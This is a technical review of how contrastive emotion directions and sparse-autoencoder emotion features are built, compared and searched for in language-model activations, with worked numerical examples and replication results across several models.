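# Agreement between contrastive emotion directions and sparse-autoencoder emotion features

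## Two ways of finding emotion in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. What a frustrated customer or a grieving friend writes next depends on how they feel, so a model that predicts text well probably needs some internal representation of emotion. Researchers look for it in two main ways. Some take the model's activations (its internal numbers) on emotional text and subtract its activations on other text. The difference is called a contrastive emotion direction, or emotion vector. Others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the activations down into many recurring components called features. This training uses no emotion labels, so the researchers then search for features that respond to emotion.

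Each method can go wrong on its own, so it matters whether the two find the same thing. Few studies have compared them directly on emotion, and much of the relevant evidence comes from work on one method alone or on other concepts, such as the language of a text. None of this evidence settles whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who computed contrastive directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, stress in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that such representations do not imply subjective experience.

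### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two, so the example here is an invented model whose activation on some token is (5, 5).

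Both methods lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction: the further an activation extends that way, the more strongly the concept is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each z is the strength of one concept in the text, and each a is the vector that represents that concept.

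Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the strong version, that models store every concept as a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that models store some concepts as directions, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such claims are well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. Using its activations, linear classifiers could distinguish black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Likewise, researchers might fail to find a direction for sadness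 only because their definition of sadness doesn't match how the model represents it.

### Subtracting averages

The contrastive method is one line of arithmetic, the difference of means:

v = mean(activations on text with the emotion) − mean(activations on comparison text)

Suppose two sad passages give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two neutral passages give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Researchers often rescale v to length 1, which here gives (0.6, 0.8).

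The direction v depends as much on the comparison text as on the emotional text. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) derives eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled examples, subtracting the average of the other seven emotions for each one. Its sadness direction therefore captures what distinguishes sadness from other emotions. A direction derived by comparing sad passages with neutral ones would also capture whatever all emotional writing has in common.

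If activations are sums of concept vectors, as Garg and colleagues write them, then v is also a sum of concept vectors, each weighted by how much more of that concept the emotional text contains on average than the neutral text. The method's main weakness is therefore that v can include concepts other than the emotion. For example, if the sad passages mention hospitals more often than the neutral ones, v will include some of the hospital concept.

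### Learning a dictionary

An SAE has two steps. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and the reconstruction is

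x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. The vector eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and cᵢ and b are learned offsets, or biases. For example, a feature might have encoder direction (1, 1), offset −6 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). On the activation (5, 5), its value is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, and it contributes 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4) to the reconstruction. On the neutral average (2, 2), the sum is 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature is inactive.

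Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ penalises poor reconstruction. The part in brackets penalises feature activity, so training favours reconstructions that use few features at a time. The coefficient λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

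SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce that sparsity. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for further sparsity. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The choice affects how reliable the size of a feature's activation is, because the penalty shrinks every value, including the correct ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that when magnitudes were allowed to readjust, they rose by 22.5% in a small penalty-trained SAE but barely changed in a TopK SAE.

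Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so part of an emotion signal could lie outside the dictionary. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), one of the few studies to use SAEs on emotion, used smaller dictionaries, including ones with 32,768 and 131,072 features for the open model Llama 3 8B. Dictionary size matters because a larger dictionary may divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

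A feature needs two directions because the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the vector that represents it. Garg and colleagues explain this with the concepts "happy" and "cat". Suppose a model represents "happy" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (1, 1). A text with happiness 2 and cat content 3 then has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with the "happy" vector is 5, which includes the cat content. The dot product with (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the "cat" vector, is 2, the correct amount of happiness. Accordingly, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, uses a feature's encoder direction for detection and its decoder direction for steering. The difference of means is a sum of vectors that represent concepts, so its natural counterpart in an SAE is the decoder direction.

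### What the researcher supplies

To build a contrastive direction, a researcher has to choose the emotion in advance and provide text labeled with it. An SAE is trained without concept labels, on activations usually taken from a broad mix of text. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. These descriptions can be poor. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic labels they used often described particular tokens and missed more abstract concepts.

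Researchers can easily lose this independence by choosing as the "sadness feature" whichever of 131,072 features fires most on the same sad passages that produced v. Some agreement with v is then almost guaranteed.

### Comparing, reading and intervening

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For v = (3, 4) and the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), it is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Between v and (−4, 3) it is 0, and between v and (−3, −4) it is −1. In thousands of dimensions, random directions have cosines close to 0, so a modest cosine can still be well above chance.

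The cosine between two directions can change even when the model's predictions don't. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, one can stretch or skew a model's final-layer activations and adjust its output matrix to compensate, leaving every prediction the same. For example, halving the second number in every activation changes the cosine between the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) from 0 to −0.58. Park and colleagues propose a different way of measuring angles, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, which the ordinary cosine doesn't guarantee.

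A projection measures how much of an activation lies along a direction, and researchers use it to measure the emotion. With the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The neutral average has a projection of 2.8 and the sad average has one of 7.8, so by this measure the token looks nearly as sad as the sad passages.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) turns (5, 5) into (8, 9) and raises the projection from 7 to 12. With an SAE, a researcher can fix a feature at a chosen value. Raising the example feature from 4 to 10 adds 6 × (0.8, 0.6) and gives (9.8, 8.6). When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

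Ablation removes something to see what depends on it. Ablating a direction means subtracting the activation's whole projection onto it, as *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) does for directions that encode the language of a text. In the example, this gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0. Ablating the example feature means changing its value from 4 to 0, which subtracts (3.2, 2.4) from the activation and leaves (1.8, 2.6).

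The logit lens multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If the row for "tears" is (1, 2) and the row for "party" is (1, −2), the direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 2.2 on "tears" and −1.0 on "party", so adding it makes "tears" more likely. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the direction for "sad" promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The lens shows only the direction's direct effect on the output, not what later layers would do with it.

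### Why agreement would be evidence

The characteristic errors of the two methods have different origins. A contrastive direction picks up incidental details of its text, like the hospitals above, while an SAE's features depend partly on chance in its training run, such as the random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that this effect can be considerable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a sparse decomposition is one valid solution among many, and that its components need not match human concepts. Training a general-purpose SAE would not reproduce the quirks of one set of sad stories, and subtracting averages involves no random starting weights. If both methods find the same representation of sadness, neither source of error is a likely explanation.

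But both methods start from the same activations, so they can make the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead fish. It reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks. Presumably a random network still passes along some information about which words a text contains, and sad texts contain sad words. The two methods could agree perfectly by detecting only that information. The obvious safeguard is to repeat the comparison on a copy of the model with randomised weights and count only the agreement that exceeds what the copy produces.

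Both methods would also miss curvature in how a model represents emotions. If a model stored emotions in something like the circle it uses for weekdays, both methods would still return straight directions.

### Three separate questions

"Agreement" between a contrastive direction and an SAE feature can mean that they point the same way, respond to the same text, or have the same effects when a researcher adds or removes them. Park and colleagues distinguish three matching senses of linear representation: a concept can be a subspace, something a linear classifier can measure, or something one can change by adding a vector. They prove that the three senses fit together under their special measure of angles. Lee and colleagues point out that this proof covers only a model's last layer. Emotion studies often use earlier layers (Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use one about two-thirds of the way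 through), where the three kinds of agreement need to be tested separately.

Experiments on concepts other than emotion show how far the two methods can disagree. Bal built a toy model in which the true directions were known, trained SAEs on it, and took the 22 concepts that the model represented well. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.90 that never fired when the concept was present. In a well-trained SAE, only 2 did. Part of the cause is that a model short of space may store two concepts as exact opposites along one line. Because Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, a single feature could count as a match for both concepts while firing for only one. Steering with that feature still worked for the concept it did not fire for. The toy model does not show how common this is in practice, and Bal's check on a real model was small.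 In GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a close match, and 1 of those 7 matches did not fire for its concept. Still, if a model stored joy and sadness as opposites, a comparison that ignored the sign could match one feature to both emotions even though it fired for only one.

Vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, derived steering vectors for 36 assistant behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour were clearly distinct but steered about equally well. A low cosine similarity between an emotion direction and an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that their effects differ.

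Good detection does not ensure good control either. Wu and colleagues first chose SAE features by their labels, then replaced each one with the feature that best separated labelled examples of the concept from examples without it. Average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering scores fell from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2.

An example involving emotion from Templeton and colleagues shows the same gap within a single prompt. John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the model must complete "John feels". Ablation showed that the two features contributing most to "sad" over "happy" were one for the desire to be alone and one for sadness. Excluding features that respond to the start of any text, the three that fired most strongly were the one for the desire to be alone, one for the word "alone", and one for the "be" in "want to be".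 The sadness feature was not among them.

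## Building the contrastive direction

To build a contrastive direction for an emotion, a researcher must choose which text to average, what to subtract, and which layer and tokens to read. Researchers commonly either have the model answer questions in an emotional manner and then in the opposite manner, or collect stories about many emotions and compare each emotion with the average of them all.

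### Paired prompts

The first recipe comes from work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as altruism. The researcher writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt asks for the emotion and the other for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each answer. The direction is the average difference between paired answers:

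v = mean(activation with the emotion − activation with its opposite)

*Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions for each trait. Models sometimes ignore the instruction, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) filters the answer pairs. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the filter keeps a pair only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative answer scores below 50.

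Both answers address the same question, so most of the topic cancels. Differences in writing style remain, so v can still reflect incidental details such as exclamation marks.

The same method works for emotions in the open model Qwen3-14B. For each of joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger, five emotional system prompts and five opposite ones are each paired with 20 questions, giving 100 answers of each kind. The seven resulting vectors lie close together. One way to separate them is to subtract from each vector the part that a combination of the other six could reproduce, which leaves a remainder perpendicular to those six.

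That remedy can understate how well an SAE feature matches an emotion direction. Suppose love is (1, 0) and joy is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the love component from joy leaves (0, 0.6), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the original joy vector. A feature that matched the original perfectly would also have a cosine of only 0.6 with the new vector, because the remedy deletes something that joy and love really share.

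### One emotion against many

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its own test material. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of the same 100 topics, with a character experiencing the emotion in every story. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion, which gives one vector μ per emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions:

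v = μ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁)/171

The last step removes directions along which even unemotional text varies a lot. The researchers collected activations on neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors, in order. They kept the top components p₁, p₂ and so on, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and subtracted the emotion vector's projection onto each:

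v_clean = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, this reduced some of the token-to-token noise in their readings, but their qualitative findings also held without it.

The stories seem to depict the intended emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of the same size from the original prompt and checked 300 stories by hand. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used its name, though Hollowell was the only person checking. Hollowell studied the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

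Cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' variance in Gemma. The cosine between a vector and its cleaned version is the square root of the share of variance that remains, so here it should typically be about 0.9. Even a feature identical to the raw direction would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.9 with the cleaned one.

### How the comparison set changes the direction

In the earlier two-number example, the sad passages had an average activation of (5, 6) and the neutral ones (2, 2). Suppose that joyful passages average (6, 2) and angry ones (7, 4), so that the mean of the three emotions is (6, 4). All three emotions have a higher first number than neutral text, so the first number mostly reflects whether a text is emotional. Suppose also that an SAE has two candidate features for sadness, A with decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and B with decoder direction (−0.6, 0.8).

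| Subtracted from the sad average | Direction for sadness | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text (2, 2) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Joy (6, 2) | (−1, 4) | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the three emotions (6, 4) | (−1, 2) | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Every row uses the same model and SAE. A researcher who subtracted neutral text would pick A as the sadness feature, and one who subtracted the mean would pick B. Both choices would be valid, and they differ because only A includes what the three emotions share.

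Subtracting the opposite emotion merges the two into one axis, because in any model the direction for joy is the exact reverse of the direction for sadness. In the example, the joy direction would be (1, −4). An SAE can still have a separate feature for each emotion. Suppose a model represents sadness as (1, 0) and joy as (0, 1), and the SAE recovers both perfectly. The merged axis is (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the sadness feature and −0.71 with the joy feature, so even a perfect SAE could not score above 0.71 in this case.

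Subtracting the mean of many emotions raises the maximum possible cosine between the contrastive direction and the feature's decoder direction. If N emotions have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the maximum is √(1 − 1/N), which is 0.93 for seven emotions and 0.997 for 171. But this assumes that the feature contains nothing common to all emotions. If its decoder direction were an equal mixture of a component shared by all emotions and one specific to its emotion, the maximum would fall to about 0.71, even with 171 emotions.

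Subtracting the mean also makes the vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosines between emotions of opposite valence (pleasantness), such as joy and sadness, but subtracting the mean doesn't guarantee that these particular pairs will have them. The decoder directions of sparse-autoencoder features don't have to add up to zero, so those for joy and sadness could have a positive cosine.

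Average activations can share a large component that is removed by subtracting their overall mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from the small model Pythia-160m into clusters and found a mean pairwise cosine of 0.362 between the cluster averages. Subtracting the overall mean reduced it to 0.002. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applied a variant of Anthropic's recipe to two open models. It projected out the neutral components but, according to its formula, did not subtract the mean across emotions. Its vectors may therefore share a large component that would distort their cosines with SAE features.

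If each emotion counts equally, subtracting the mean of all N emotions from one emotion's mean gives a vector in the same direction as subtracting the mean of the other N − 1, only slightly shorter. The choice between these baselines therefore makes little difference. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) recommends subtracting the average of the whole dataset when there are no matched opposites, while *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts 500 sentences for one emotion with 500 drawn from the other five.

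Calling a mean of emotions "neutral" is more misleading. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B respond to the same event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They averaged the activations from the six responses and subtracted that mean as a neutral baseline. This cancels the event's details very well. But four of the six emotions are unpleasant, so the baseline probably is too, and subtracting it would remove some of the unpleasantness from the sadness direction.

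The comparison set can also change what a direction does. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with a vector computed as negative minus positive sentiment. The win ratio was 0.72 on negative prompts but 0.21 on positive ones. To steer towards sentiment in general, the paper proposes averaging both poles and subtracting neutral text.

### Which layer and which tokens

Early layers respond more to individual words, and later layers more to their meaning in context. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a user wrote about *not* feeling an emotion, the emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in early layers but dropped to near zero by the late ones. A direction from an early layer might therefore match an SAE feature for the word "sad" better than one for sadness.

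*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 20 emotion vectors at four depths in SmolLM2-1.7B. Their mean pairwise cosine was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.357 halfway, 0.407 at three quarters and 0.930 at the end. The paper concludes that the middle layers separate emotions best. But vectors that add up to zero could not have a mean cosine of 0.960, so these vectors must still contain a shared component. Some of the difference between depths may simply reflect the size of that component.

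The direction also depends on which tokens are used. Sofroniew and colleagues average over most of a story, *Persona Matters* averages over the whole answer, and Wang and colleagues use only the last token. In a dialogue, a researcher must also decide whose emotion the label describes. Sofroniew and colleagues compute one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's, and the two vectors for a given emotion are nearly perpendicular. An SAE feature could therefore match one anger vector perfectly and look unrelated to the other.

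Even a good direction for a passage may not be strongest on the tokens a reader would expect. Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents and found that at least 52% of them peaked on tokens with no concept of their own. When a document contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A researcher who looks for SAE features by their single strongest token could easily miss the one that matches a contrastive direction.

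### Why the SAE must come from the same layer and model

A cosine compares two lists of numbers entry by entry, so it is meaningful only if matching entries refer to the same thing. This usually isn't true of activations from different models. The three sizes of Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) have activations of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 numbers, so a cosine between them isn't defined. If two models have the same width, the cosine is defined, but the first number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the first number in the other's.

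Layers of a single model have more in common, since each adds to the same residual stream, but directions can still change between them. Van der Ben and colleagues looked for a valence direction at each layer of Apertus-8B. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed much the same from layer 22 to layer 31. But the absolute cosine between valence directions at different layers never exceeded 0.49 on stories that Apertus had written, though noise may explain part of this. An SAE from a neighbouring layer could therefore contain the right feature and still appear to disagree with the contrastive direction.

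The rule has a partial exception for a base model and its chat version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) took an SAE trained on base Gemma 2 2B and replaced the activations of both versions with its reconstructions. Prediction loss rose by 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version, so the SAE worked almost as well on a model it wasn't trained on. *Group-SAE* (2024) cites similar evidence, along with some evidence that SAEs transfer between layers. But loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so it could hide changes that chat training makes to emotion features in particular. It is safer to take the direction from the exact model the SAE was trained on.

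Differences in how software libraries number layers can also cause an off-by-one error. The output of block 11 in TransformerLens is entry 12 in the list that Hugging Face returns, because that list starts with the input embedding. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with both libraries and, with the layer positions matched, got an average cosine of 0.999998 between the two sets.

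### The resulting geometry and its replications

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to their 171 vectors. The first component explained about 27% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained about 14% and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal (intensity). For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

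Valence has replicated well in open models, and arousal less reliably. In base Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell obtained correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but does not count arousal as replicated. Arousal was unstable before layer 27 of 46, and it no longer fell on the second component when Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 rated emotions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the work to six Gemma 2 models. In the smallest base model, moving from layer 17 to layer 18 raised the arousal correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, nearly as much as going from the smallest base model to the largest.

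| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2, six versions | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Van der Ben and colleagues report the best correlation from any layer and use a different set of human ratings, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Their arousal results also depended on which model wrote the stories. Both models exceeded 0.40 with stories by Gemma, but neither exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus. The valence correlation in Apertus-8B was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, whereas in Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early and collapsed around layer 18 of 42. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in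 LLMs* (2026) likewise found valence on the first component, with a correlation of 0.89 at layer 4, and arousal spread over several later components.

This geometry is only weak evidence that the vectors capture anything beyond vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues call it a sanity check and expected a simple text-embedding model to show something similar. Hollowell tested this by building the vectors from Gemma's embedding table, which assigns each token a fixed vector before any layer runs. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, so the later layers seem to contribute more to it.

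Similar geometry also does not mean that directions from different recipes are interchangeable. Jeong used one recipe to compare how 21 emotions were arranged in models from five families, and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong then compared two sets of vectors for the same model, from recipes that differed in eight settings, including the layer, the token position and whether to subtract neutral text or the overall mean. The correlation was 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong did not test the settings one at a time, and describes one recipe inconsistently, saying in one place that it used lower numerical precision. That could explain part of the drop, since lower precision alone cut the correlation to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Even so, two contrastive recipes can evidently disagree more than one would want a contrastive direction and an SAE to.

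### What a comparison should report

Anthropic's published description covers most of the recipe, but Hollowell still had to choose the exact layer, create new neutral transcripts and decide which end of each component to call positive. Signs can matter: *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which repeated the full recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, found a strong relation between steering and the model's preferences, but in the opposite direction from Claude's. A study that compares a contrastive direction with SAE features should therefore state:

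- the exact version of the model, the numerical precision, the layer and the position within it, for both the direction and the SAE;
- who or what wrote the text, how many passages and topics there were, and whose emotion the labels describe;
- what the researchers subtracted, with the full list of emotions if it was a mean;
- which tokens they averaged over, and whether they used a chat format;
- any cleaning or separation of the vectors, with cosines before and after;
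- how they chose the layer, and whether they did so before seeing the SAE results;
- how closely directions from two halves of the text agree (split-half reliability).

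## Finding the emotion features in a dictionary

To compare a contrastive direction with SAE emotion features, a researcher must first find those features. A dictionary of 16,384 or 131,072 features may contain one for sadness, several, or none. Researchers mainly search by reading automatic labels, ranking features by how much more strongly they fire on emotional than neutral text, checking which words each feature promotes, or changing a feature and observing the output. These methods can return different features from the same dictionary, so the choice of method can determine whether the SAE seems to agree with the contrastive direction.

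### Searching the labels

The quickest way to find a sadness feature is to search for "sadness" on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with labels written by language models. Many of these labels describe only the text that activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature does to the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe both the activating text and the effect on the output for features of Gemma 2 2B. They obtained reliable descriptions of both for 215 features, and the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of these. Usually the meanings were still related. For example, one feature activates on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu.

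In one of their examples, a feature that fires on the word "alone" makes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" more likely. Its Neuronpedia label is "Isolation and individualism", so a search for negative emotions would miss it.

Features can also be labelled using human annotations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires predicts the tag. The resulting labels described the features' effects under steering better than Neuronpedia's labels did. The same method could use posts that people have labelled with emotions, but it would find features only for the emotions people had labelled, and it would depend on supervision as much as a contrastive direction does.

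### Ranking by contrast

Most searches for emotion features run the SAE on emotional and neutral text and keep the features whose activations differ most. A common score is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on emotional text − mean activation on neutral text) / s

Here s is the typical spread of the feature's activations within each kind of text. A feature that averages 6 on sad passages and 2 on neutral ones, with a spread of 2, has d = 2.

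A feature can score highly because it responds to a few telltale words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed this for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They ranked features by d on reasoning and non-reasoning text, kept the top 100, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text. These insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature tracked reasoning reliably through all the tests.

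Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favours such features. A word like "wait" recurs in many reasoning texts, so a single feature can capture it. The reasoning varies from text to text, so representing it would take many small activations, and training penalises each one. Their proof covers only an idealised SAE. Emotion plausibly has the same structure, since "tears" recurs in sad stories while the events that make them sad vary.

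To distinguish a feature for sadness from one for sad words, researchers can test it on sad passages with the sad words removed, and on passages that use those words without sadness, such as instructions for chopping onions without tears. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies both tests to kinds of reasoning. With the verbal cues removed, the best feature from an SAE trained on chunks of text still detected 66% of passages that involved backtracking, while the best features from SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. Contrastive directions usually average over whole passages, so a direction could capture the mood of a story while every feature in a token-level SAE captured only its vocabulary.

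The choice of comparison text matters here too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for the features behind the philosophical vocabulary that small models use when asked what fascinates them. Their score averages two contrasts, one with answers to the same questions that lacked this vocabulary and one with answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. For sadness, the equivalent contrasts would be with text about other emotions, which screens out features for emotional writing in general, and with neutral text.

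### 310 features from eight emotions

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, selected features using only a contrast between emotional and neutral text. Glover ran Gemma 3 1B on eight emotional texts, for hope, grief, rage, joy, fear, love, betrayal and awe, and on eight factual ones about subjects such as cooking and the weather. A feature qualified if its activation was above 5 on emotional text and below 1 on neutral text. At layer 22, 310 of the SAE's 16,384 features qualified.

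According to Glover, eight emotions yield so many features because a passage about grief also activates features for absence, loneliness, memory and physical heaviness. That is a good reason to expect a long list, but it also means many of the 310 features may not be emotion features. A feature for memory would pass the filter, and one for personal narrative might too, since the neutral texts were factual. With one text per emotion, the filter cannot distinguish a feature for grief from a feature for some detail of the grief text.

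The feature activations were also similar across emotions, with an average cosine of 0.88 and a low of 0.82, between love and betrayal. When Glover added a full emotion pattern to the model's activations, the output was the same whichever emotion the pattern came from. Glover then kept only the 50 features that differed most from the average across experiences, and the effects became distinct. In a story about a man walking into a dark forest, the fear pattern made him look for a way out, and the hope pattern added a warm light. However, Glover's formula selects those 50 features from the whole dictionary rather than from the 310, so these effects do not confirm that the 310 are emotion features.

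Glover also describes the 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as SAE features, but they are contrastive directions. If the resemblance Glover sees between the two sets of results held up, it would therefore be a resemblance between the two methods. Glover did not test this by computing contrastive directions for Gemma.

### Promoted words and causal effects

The logit lens can find emotion features without emotional text. A researcher lists words for an emotion, such as "anger", "fury" and "wrath", and ranks every feature by how strongly its decoder direction promotes those words. Scanning a whole dictionary takes seconds. The search misses features that influence emotion only through later layers, and it works poorly for words that the model splits into several tokens. Gemma 2, for example, splits the French word for sadness, "tristesse", into "trist" and "esse".

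Features that detect a concept are often different from those that produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that the logit lens ranks highest for it. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those words. For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more probable those words became. Few features in Gemma 2 scored highly on both. A feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, while one that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

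A ranking by activation and a ranking by effect could therefore return entirely different features for the same emotion. Depth also matters, since Arad and colleagues found high input scores in early layers and high output scores in the last third of the model. Output scores were typically near zero in the first half.

Measuring the effect on the output is the most direct of the four searches, but it also takes the most compute if the model has to write whole passages. The output score needs only a single prediction, but it misses features whose effects don't match their promoted words. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) measures effects on a task instead, selecting features that causally affect emotion recognition.

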